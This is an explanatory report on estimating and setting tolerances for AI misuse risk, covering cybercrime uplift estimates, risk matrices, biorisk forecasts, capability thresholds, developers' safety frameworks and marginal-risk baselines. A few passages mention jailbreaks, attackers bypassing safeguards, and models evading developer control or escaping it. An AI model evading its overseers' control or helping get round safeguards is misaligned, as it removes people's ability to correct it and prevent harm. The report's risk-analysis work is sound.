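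Research on biology shows that how much AI helps novices depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The effect was much weaker in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, found no improvement on its main outcome, but so few people in either group succeeded that this result is not very informative. AI did help novices get further through the procedures.

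For the developer, this suggests using different evidence for different steps. Finding a flaw is computer work, so a trial or a benchmark can test it fairly realistically. Getting into a firm depends on how its staff react, which neither can show. Trials can also understate what AI contributes. In Zhang's study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so later users may get more out of the same models.

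Reports of real incidents would be the best evidence, since they record actual harm. However, Murray and colleagues judge that there are too few incidents involving AI for statistical analysis, and that past incidents are a poor guide to what a new model can do. GovAI adds that the data on cybercrime are too incomplete to show a gradual increase caused by AI. In the flaw-finding example, the extra $61 million would be about 1/8,000 of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime, so global totals could not confirm or refute it. The developer would need narrower evidence, such as insurance claims from small firms that run particular software, or traces of the model's output in attackers' tools.

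### How far to trust the result

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They suggest using the results to compare risks and to see whether each is rising or falling. No one has yet checked the estimates against what happened afterwards, and several features of the study also give reason for caution.

The experts differed most on quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always give wider ranges, so some were probably overconfident. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Nine volunteers are also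 too few to represent the profession.

The model also assumes that defenders do not respond, although they can use AI too. In the flaw-finding example, suppliers and firms would have to cut the chance of success from 3% to about 0.7% to bring the yearly harm back to $20 million. The range for the total describes uncertainty about an average, so it understates the chance of rare and very large losses. Each of the nine scenarios is narrow, and adding them up would not give the total risk from AI in cybercrime.

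The argument for using numbers anyway is that they show where people disagree. In the online discussion, some experts argued that AI would not bring in many new gangs, because the main obstacle for newcomers is gaining the trust of an established criminal network. They cited one network that had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work independently, using old ransomware that anyone can download. Researchers can investigate this disagreement, for instance by watching criminal forums.

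Nuclear power offers some support for this view. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to put probabilities on reactor accidents. It found that small failures contributed more to the danger than the single huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked the study's figures, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its endorsement. But two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with small failures. The comparison has limits, since reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, which do not change their behaviour to defeat safety systems.

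Breaking the risk into steps can also hide disagreement. Two experts might agree on every step and still expect very different totals, because one thinks the formula leaves out something important, such as new defences. The product of the steps would then look like a consensus. The developer can guard against this by asking each expert to estimate the yearly harm directly before showing them the calculated figure. A large gap between the two figures is a reason to look for a missing step.

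The developer should therefore record the $81 million estimate with its range, its baseline, the source of each number, and the number that would change the total most if it were wrong. For the flaw-finding model, that is probably the number of groups, because the SaferAI experts differed so much on counts of this kind.

This kind of calculation suits frequent, ordinary attacks, where there is at least some record to start from. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, reached a similar view after convening experts. It recommends numerical estimates for the AI risks that people can model. For risks where the margins of error are unacceptably large, it recommends working systematically through scenarios or sources of risk, while still stating clearly how high the risk is.

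## What to do when the size of the harm is unknown

The $81 million estimate covers attacks on small firms and leaves out rarer, larger events. Suppose someone uses the flaw-finding model to attack a program that thousands of hospitals, banks and shops rely on, and the resulting outage costs $10 billion. The NotPetya malware did about that much damage in 2017, according to a White House estimate, as it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The US government blamed the Russian military for the attack.

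To include the outage, the developer has to know how much the model adds to the yearly chance of one. One past attack of that size is not enough to estimate this increase. The table combines each of three made-up values for it with the $61 million a year in harm that the model adds through attacks on small firms.

| Added yearly chance of the outage | Expected yearly loss from the outage | Total with the attacks on small firms |
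|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | $66 million |
| 1 in 200 | $50 million | $111 million |
| 1 in 20 | $500 million | $561 million |

Once the added chance of the outage exceeds about 1 in 160, the outage adds more expected harm than all the extra attacks on small firms. The estimates of gangs, attempts and success rates then matter less than that added chance, which nobody knows.

Averaging the three answers doesn't help much. With equal weights, the expected loss from the outage is $185 million, but nine-tenths of that comes from the 1-in-20 answer. Experience will not settle the question soon either. The chance of ten years without an outage caused by the model is 60% if the true figure is 1 in 20, and 95% if it is 1 in 200.

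### Losses with heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. Human height has thin tails, so adding the tallest person in the country to a crowd of a thousand barely changes the crowd's average height. Losses from wars, epidemics and cyberattacks have heavy tails, so one event can do more damage than all the others combined.

Expected loss can depend heavily on the largest loss an analyst includes. Suppose a $100 million loss has a yearly chance of 1 in 10, a $1 billion loss 1 in 100, and a $10 billion loss 1 in 1,000. Each size adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total keeps growing as the analyst extends the pattern to larger sizes. If each size is instead only five times rarer than the one before, the three sizes add $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, and the largest always adds more than all the smaller ones together. An analyst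 who stops at $10 billion then gets an expected yearly loss of $70 million, while one who continues to $1 trillion gets $310 million. Most short records would contain none of the largest losses, so an average of past losses would usually be too low.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in a 2009 paper on climate change. Scientists have to infer how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide from limited data, so they are unsure of both the middle and the width of the range of possible values. Allowing for both kinds of doubt makes the tail heavier, so the chance of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets larger. Weitzman combined this with a standard economic formula for how much people suffer as they become poorer, in which the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss can then be infinite, because the harm can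 grow faster than its probability shrinks. Weitzman accepted that a real calculation needs a cap on the loss, but he stressed that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

The main objection, from William Nordhaus and other economists, is that the infinity comes from the formula and not from the climate. If the formula were right, people would give up almost everything they own to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way. If the worst loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too, and governments can compare it with the cost of prevention. The objection refutes the infinite result but not the weaker claim that the largest and least understood losses can dominate the total, as in the second invented series, where every loss is finite.

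### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid that gives each risk a priority based on its likelihood and severity scores in the risk register. In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

In the following invented example, a likelihood of 3 means a 1–5% chance and a likelihood of 4 means a 5–25% chance, as in the UK's national register. A severity of 4 means a loss between $100 million and $1 billion.

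| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 6% |
| Loss | $900 million | $150 million |
| Matrix score | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Expected loss | $36 million | $9 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. It puts their similar probabilities in different bands and their very different losses in the same band.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and clearly compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. It does worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and can then be worse than choosing at random. AI misuse fits this pattern, since small frauds are common and catastrophes are rare.

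The outage shows the same fault. On the UK toolkit's scales for AI projects, it scores 5 whether its chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200, and 10 if its chance is 1 in 20, although the expected loss rises a hundredfold over that range. Attacks on small firms are nearly certain and also reach the top impact level, so they score 25. They would rank above the outage even if the outage's expected loss were eight times as large.

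### Bands ten times apart

The older alternative to a risk matrix is the kind of probability study that nuclear engineers use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that this method assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance. It also finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes uncertainty in words and gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to use for deciding what to fix first.

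Wisakanto and colleagues propose that assessors place each risk in a broad likelihood band, with bands about a factor of ten apart, instead of estimating an exact probability. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with written examples to help different assessors apply them consistently. A matrix combines likelihood and severity into ten levels of risk, and assessors record their assumptions and doubts at each step.

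To find the likelihood, they multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. For the flaw-finding model, the first is close to 1 because the developer's tests have already shown the capability. Suppose the developer puts the chance that someone uses the model to attack widely shared software in a given year at 1 in 10, and the chance that such an attack leads to a $10 billion outage at 1 in 20. The result is about 1 in 200. If both of these invented guesses are three times too high, the true figure is about 1 in 1,800, and if both are three times too low, it is about 1 in 22. Errors of this size are fairly ordinary, and they cover nearly the whole range in the first table. The developer would also have to subtract the baseline chance of such an outage.

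Tenfold bands remove the worst faults Cox described. The three answers for the outage now fall in three different bands, so the disagreement is visible. When severity also rises tenfold at each step, an assessor can add the likelihood and severity levels, because one step up on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about ten. But two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of up to 100, and a risk can be up to ten times larger than one ranked a single step above it. Risks ranked two or more steps apart are always in the right order.

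Sorting estimates into bands does not establish which estimate is correct. If one expert estimates 1 in 2,000 and another estimates 1 in 20, the assessor records that they are two bands apart, and someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

### How far experts disagree about epidemics

Epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, are the best-studied case of this kind of disagreement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that opinion matters so much here because there have been practically no attempts at a sophisticated modern biological attack, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. In cybersecurity, by contrast, they can draw on decades of breach reports.

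The largest survey is by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, gives the main results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

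In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round safeguards), and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

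Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts who stood by both answers would have had to raise their forecast about fivefold immediately.

Individual forecasts vary widely, which a median doesn't show. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a separate group of 77 forecasters about a similar event, which also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion or more. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the group answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

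Estimates of a disaster's probability can differ by a larger factor when the disaster is larger. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the answers of superforecasters and biological risk experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament. For a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters' median estimate was 0.8% and the experts' was 3%. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 0.01% and 1%.

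Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examined only epidemics caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. He estimated how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own figures. For several inputs, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The group's uncertainty spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths, because each step added assumptions.

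| Estimate | Yearly chance without the added AI ability | With the added AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert of Williams and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti, lone attackers only | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers of Righetti, lone attackers only | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The three rows differ less in the ratio than in the level of risk, since in each the AI ability multiplies the risk by five to seven. But the estimates are not independent. Righetti helped write the survey study, and his reviewers read his reasoning before giving their own figures, so their figures may have stayed close to his.

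### Ranges, margins and better information

A developer that does not know the size of the harm has several options, each with a drawback. The easiest is to report a range instead of a single number, as Righetti does. A range is more honest, but it does not settle whether to release the model. The top of his range for a world with the AI ability is 13 times its middle, so managers who want to release a model can quote the middle and their critics can quote the top. The company can prevent this by choosing which point in the range it will use before it sees the results.

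Another response is to add a safety margin by acting as if the risk were larger than estimated. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for dangers that nobody has thought of. But the margin has to match the uncertainty. Doubling the 1-in-200 estimate for the outage gives 1 in 100, still far below the highest answer. A tenfold margin would cover it, but if the true chance is 1 in 2,000, the developer would be treating the risk as 100 times larger than it is. It might then withhold the model from hospital engineers who could have used it to repair their systems.

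The developer can also gather more information before it decides. The most useful research would rule out the highest answer, 1 in 20. If the developer could do that and gave the other two answers equal weight, the expected loss from the outage would fall from $185 million to $27.5 million. It could test the model on the few programs that thousands of organisations share, and ask suppliers how quickly they can repair a serious flaw. This work would delay the decision, and in the meantime defenders would go without the model and a rival may release a similar one.

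New evidence can also change estimates of harm only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast for a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers, and some may have moved towards the group. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the median would rise only to 0.7%. A large trial therefore moves the median by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the 200-fold difference between the forecasters' estimates.

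A trial measures skill, but much of the disagreement about the size of the harm is about other things. Righetti found that raising the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10%, with everything else unchanged, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Making one graduate in a million willing to attempt an attack, again with everything else unchanged, left them below 33,000. Both changes together raised expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year. A developer can test the success rate in a laboratory but has no comparable way to test how many graduates would attempt an attack.

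### Treating a threshold as crossed

A capability threshold normally triggers safeguards only once tests show that a model has reached it. Under a stricter version, the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. The stricter version gives developers more reason to test thoroughly, because weak testing leaves the safeguards in place, whereas under the ordinary rule a company that tests less will find fewer reasons to act.

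When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it applied the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company cannot rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution".

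The protections included automatic filters that read requests and answers and block certain weapons information. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic limited both problems by filtering only information about the most dangerous weapons, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It has since rewritten the policy and now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry.

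OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human help. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary, but it still paused any work with Astra, including its own research, that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also added monitoring and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. In November 2026 OpenAI released a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

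The same rule would be a greater burden for the developer of the flaw-finding model than it was for Anthropic. Few people need detailed help with biological weapons, so a filter for that subject rarely blocks legitimate work. Security engineers look for software flaws every day, so a filter that blocks criminals would also block many engineers.

The rule also needs a definition of "ruled out". Wisakanto and colleagues point out that tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability, since they can miss it. Taken literally, then, the rule would require the strongest safeguards for every model, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, while a loose reading would let a developer declare a risk ruled out whenever the safeguards became inconvenient. A workable standard might require that the model fail at easier tasks an attacker would have to complete first, and that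 outside testers agree.

### The case for precaution and the case against it

Critics of precaution argue that it gives too much power to whoever can imagine the worst disaster. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million a year, more than the cost of the extra attacks on small firms, and nobody can prove that the true chance is only one in a billion. Companies could use such claims to argue for rules that keep out smaller competitors. The evidence for a feared harm may also be weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, describes an early study in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. A later RAND study randomly assigned 45 people to teams with or without a chatbot, and the teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans. Both studies used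 models that are far out of date, so they are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why a vivid demonstration needs a comparison group.

Delay can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Releasing the flaw-finding model to the maintainers of the shared program could make the $10 billion outage less likely, so the added chance in the first table could be negative.

Defenders of precaution reply that an average can hide the risk of ruin. For example, a bet might increase a country's wealth by 10% in 99 years out of 100 and destroy all of it in the other year. The expected gain is 8.9% a year, so a planner who looks only at the average would take the bet every year. After a century, there would be a 63% chance that the country had nothing left. The average is high because of the possible histories in which the disaster never comes, but the country will live through only one history.

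The strength of this reply depends on whether people could recover from the harm. A $10 billion outage would be terrible for the hospitals involved, but a large economy would recover, so expected loss is a reasonable guide to that risk as long as the developer considers the full range of possible losses. An epidemic that killed millions of people could not be undone, so there is a good case for acting before the evidence is complete. The case is strongest when someone has written down a plausible route to the harm and the safeguard is cheap and easy to remove. A fear with no written route, or a safeguard that nobody would ever lift, does not meet these conditions. Anthropic's decision came close to meeting them.

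The developer can now change the outage's entry in its risk register from "likelihood unknown" to "between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 a year, possibly lower if defenders get the model first". It should also record the three probabilities behind the range, the test that could rule out the highest figure, and the deadline for running that test.

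## Setting how much risk is acceptable

The developer of the flaw-finding model estimates that releasing it would add $61 million a year in harm from attacks on small firms and raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion outage by between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs a risk tolerance, the most risk an organisation will accept, stated as a chance and a severity. The wholesaler chose one for its warehouse before it looked at any fire records. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had stated a risk tolerance in this form. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that there were still no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

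### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. No manufacturer can test for that long, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the rates, as in a fault tree. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the limit. One system alone would fail 10,000 times too often. The limit therefore affects design choices, such as whether to add a backup, well before the aircraft is finished.

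In British nuclear regulation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The English Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a tunnel collapse. It held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a new valve would halve it. Although the risk is already a tenth of the upper limit, the operator must install the valve unless it can show that the valve costs far more than the extra safety is worth.

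Both limits include a unit of exposure, a flight hour or a plant-year, so anyone can work out how many accidents they permit. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. AI has no agreed unit. If a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster from each model and has ten models in use, it has accepted a total yearly chance of about 1 in 100, assuming the risks are independent. Ten such developers would together have accepted nearly 1 in 10.

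### Why developers use capability thresholds

When developers began writing safety frameworks in 2023, nobody could estimate the chance of severe harm with much confidence, but developers could test a model's capabilities. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds that companies later published as largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both.

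Some companies use a threshold to rule out release, as Meta's framework does for a model that crosses its critical threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A test can show that the model has reached that level, but not how much risk remains after the safeguards or how much would be acceptable. OpenAI has to judge both, and the framework gives no number for either.

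Capability thresholds also do not reflect changes outside the model. If twice as many gangs attacked small firms, the flaw-finding model would cause more harm while its test scores stayed the same. Some harms, such as discrimination by software that sorts job applications, do not appear in capability scores.

The thresholds have been hard to apply even to the dangers they suit best. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

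*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies first state how much risk they accept, then use that figure to choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds because they are easier to measure.

### Turning a tolerance into indicators

Campos and colleagues describe how to make that connection. They want a tolerance expressed as a chance and an amount of harm per year. Where the harm is hard to count, a developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its chance. They give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (As a real limit, this would be very loose.)

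The developer then uses its risk model to choose two thresholds, one for a key risk indicator, such as a test score, and one for a key control indicator, such as how well the safeguards resist attack. Once the AI model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must reach the second. In the paper's fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the Cybench hacking tasks needs protection against theft at level 3 of a five-level scale from RAND. This keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third.

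Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model sets two limits, both invented for illustration. The model may add at most $50 million a year in expected harm from ordinary attacks, and at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. To check the second limit, the developer uses 1 in 200, the middle of its three estimates for the outage.

| Limit (invented) | Estimate before safeguards (invented) | Result |
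|---|---|---|
| $50 million of added expected harm a year | $61 million | Fails by about a fifth |
| 1 in 1,000 added yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 200 | Fails by a factor of five |

The developer needs limits on both expected harm and large losses. A 1 in 250 chance of a $10 billion outage adds $40 million a year to expected harm, so it would fall within a $50 million limit if it were the only risk. A limit on large losses alone would not cover thousands of small firms each losing a few days' trade. It also treats a $1 trillion loss the same as a $1.1 billion loss, so a developer whose model could cause harm on the larger scale should add a stricter limit for it.

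The second result is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the lowest estimate, 1 in 2,000, the model would pass, and at the highest, 1 in 20, it would fail by a factor of 50. The developer therefore has to specify in the limit which estimate in the range counts. The 1 in 200 figure covers only the $10 billion outage, while the limit covers every route to a loss above $1 billion. Smaller outages are probably more common, so a complete estimate would be higher.

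If the added risk is proportional to the share of criminal groups that still get useful help from the model, the safeguards must keep that share to at most 82% under the first limit and 20% under the second. The next table shows how the 20% figure changes with the model and the tolerance.

| Added yearly chance before safeguards (invented) | Tolerance (invented) | Largest share of groups that may still get help |
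|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200, the present model | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 50, a more capable successor | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 200, the present model | 1 in 500 | 40% |

The developer's key risk indicator could be the model's score at finding flaws in widely shared programs, and its key control indicator could be the share of test attackers who still get help. The control indicator has to count attackers over a whole campaign, because a group that makes five separate attempts against a filter that blocks four in five requests will get through at least once about two times in three.

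If the safeguards cannot reach 20%, Campos and colleagues recommend that the developer pause development until they can. They also recommend watching indicators outside the company, such as the use of language models in cybercrime. If that use grew, the old pair of thresholds would be too lenient, even for a model that had not changed.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance whether a good result on one limit can offset a bad one on the other. Established standards sometimes allow this if the total risk is no higher, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks rarely explain how to combine risks. In this case the developer should not allow it, because protecting small firms from fraud does not help patients at a hospital whose systems have failed.

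### Safety margins in Europe and harm figures in California

The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring limits of this kind. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer can use other criteria where tiers do not fit. It must explain how it judges whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and may go ahead only if they are. The tiers can include estimates of risk but do not have to, so a developer can comply without stating a probability of harm.

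The Code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for tests that understate what the model can do, safeguards that attackers bypass or switch off, and changes after the assessment, such as users finding ways to improve the model. If the developer of the flaw-finding model chose a margin of three, it would aim for a 1 in 3,000 chance, and its safeguards could let through only about 7% of groups instead of 20%.

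The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ on the buffer between test results and thresholds. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped a sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it judged the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure. Immature tests do make a precise figure hard to justify, but they are also a reason for a larger margin.

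California's SB 53 gives figures for the severity of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
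- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer's $1 billion limit matches the law's figure. But if a criminal group directed the attack itself, the outage might fall outside the definition because people would be overseeing the model. The law also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "material".

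Companies' own definitions can be much narrower. A $10 billion outage that a model caused without human oversight could count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, acknowledges that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the document that sets this threshold. Someone who reads that a model poses no "severe" or "catastrophic" risk should therefore check whose definition the company used.

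### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both of the developer's limits concern marginal risk, so the results depend on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines that companies use or could use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The next table applies three baselines to the harm from ordinary attacks, which is $81 million a year with the new model. All the figures are invented.

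| Baseline | Yearly harm in the baseline | Harm the new model adds | Limit of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | $20 million | $61 million | Fails |
| The developer's previous model is on sale | $45 million | $36 million | Passes |
| A rival's similar model is on sale | $70 million | $11 million | Passes |

The developer could therefore turn a failure into a pass by choosing a different baseline, without making anyone safer. Readers should distrust any claim of low marginal risk made without a stated baseline.

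There is a good argument for the last row. If criminals can already use the rival's model, withholding the new one prevents only $11 million of harm and deprives defenders of a better tool. A principle in European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, requiring them to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. That principle rules out any increase in risk, however, whereas AI companies use the comparison to justify one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people.

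The main objection is that risk accumulates. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, and each adds $40 million to yearly harm. Every model stays under the $50 million limit, but yearly harm rises from $20 million to $220 million. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe compared with the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

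Risk can grow faster if the limit on each increase is a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A rule that let each model be 50% riskier than the last would allow harm to reach 7.6 times its original level after five releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk can grow exponentially in this way if developers measure new models against existing ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases as absolute amounts, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

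Measuring marginal risk can also make each developer's share look small when the total is large. In a debate under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one side argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. The other side replied with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so each adds only about 3 percentage points.

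By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

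Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that a company can confirm such facts, since it would have to assess a rival model's abilities and safeguards from outside. Even with perfect information, releasing a second model might raise total risk. Criminals may not know about the weaker model, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage with the two models together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed. And if a model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

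A developer can avoid most of these problems by applying its limit to a fixed, dated baseline, such as the world before its first model, and reporting the increase over current models separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes fixed historical standards as one of two approaches that developers consider. However, once rivals have pushed the total risk above the limit, every new model fails, including one that would change little. The developer then has to stop or admit that it is going ahead even though the total risk is too high.

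### Anthropic's change of rule

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for that choice. Its first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The only exception was an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

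Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share its findings about threats with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Developers should make a strong argument that their models would not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons, which would probably require security at about level 4 of RAND's scale. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own.

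Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so no developer acting alone can produce the result that all of them want. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action, that US politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

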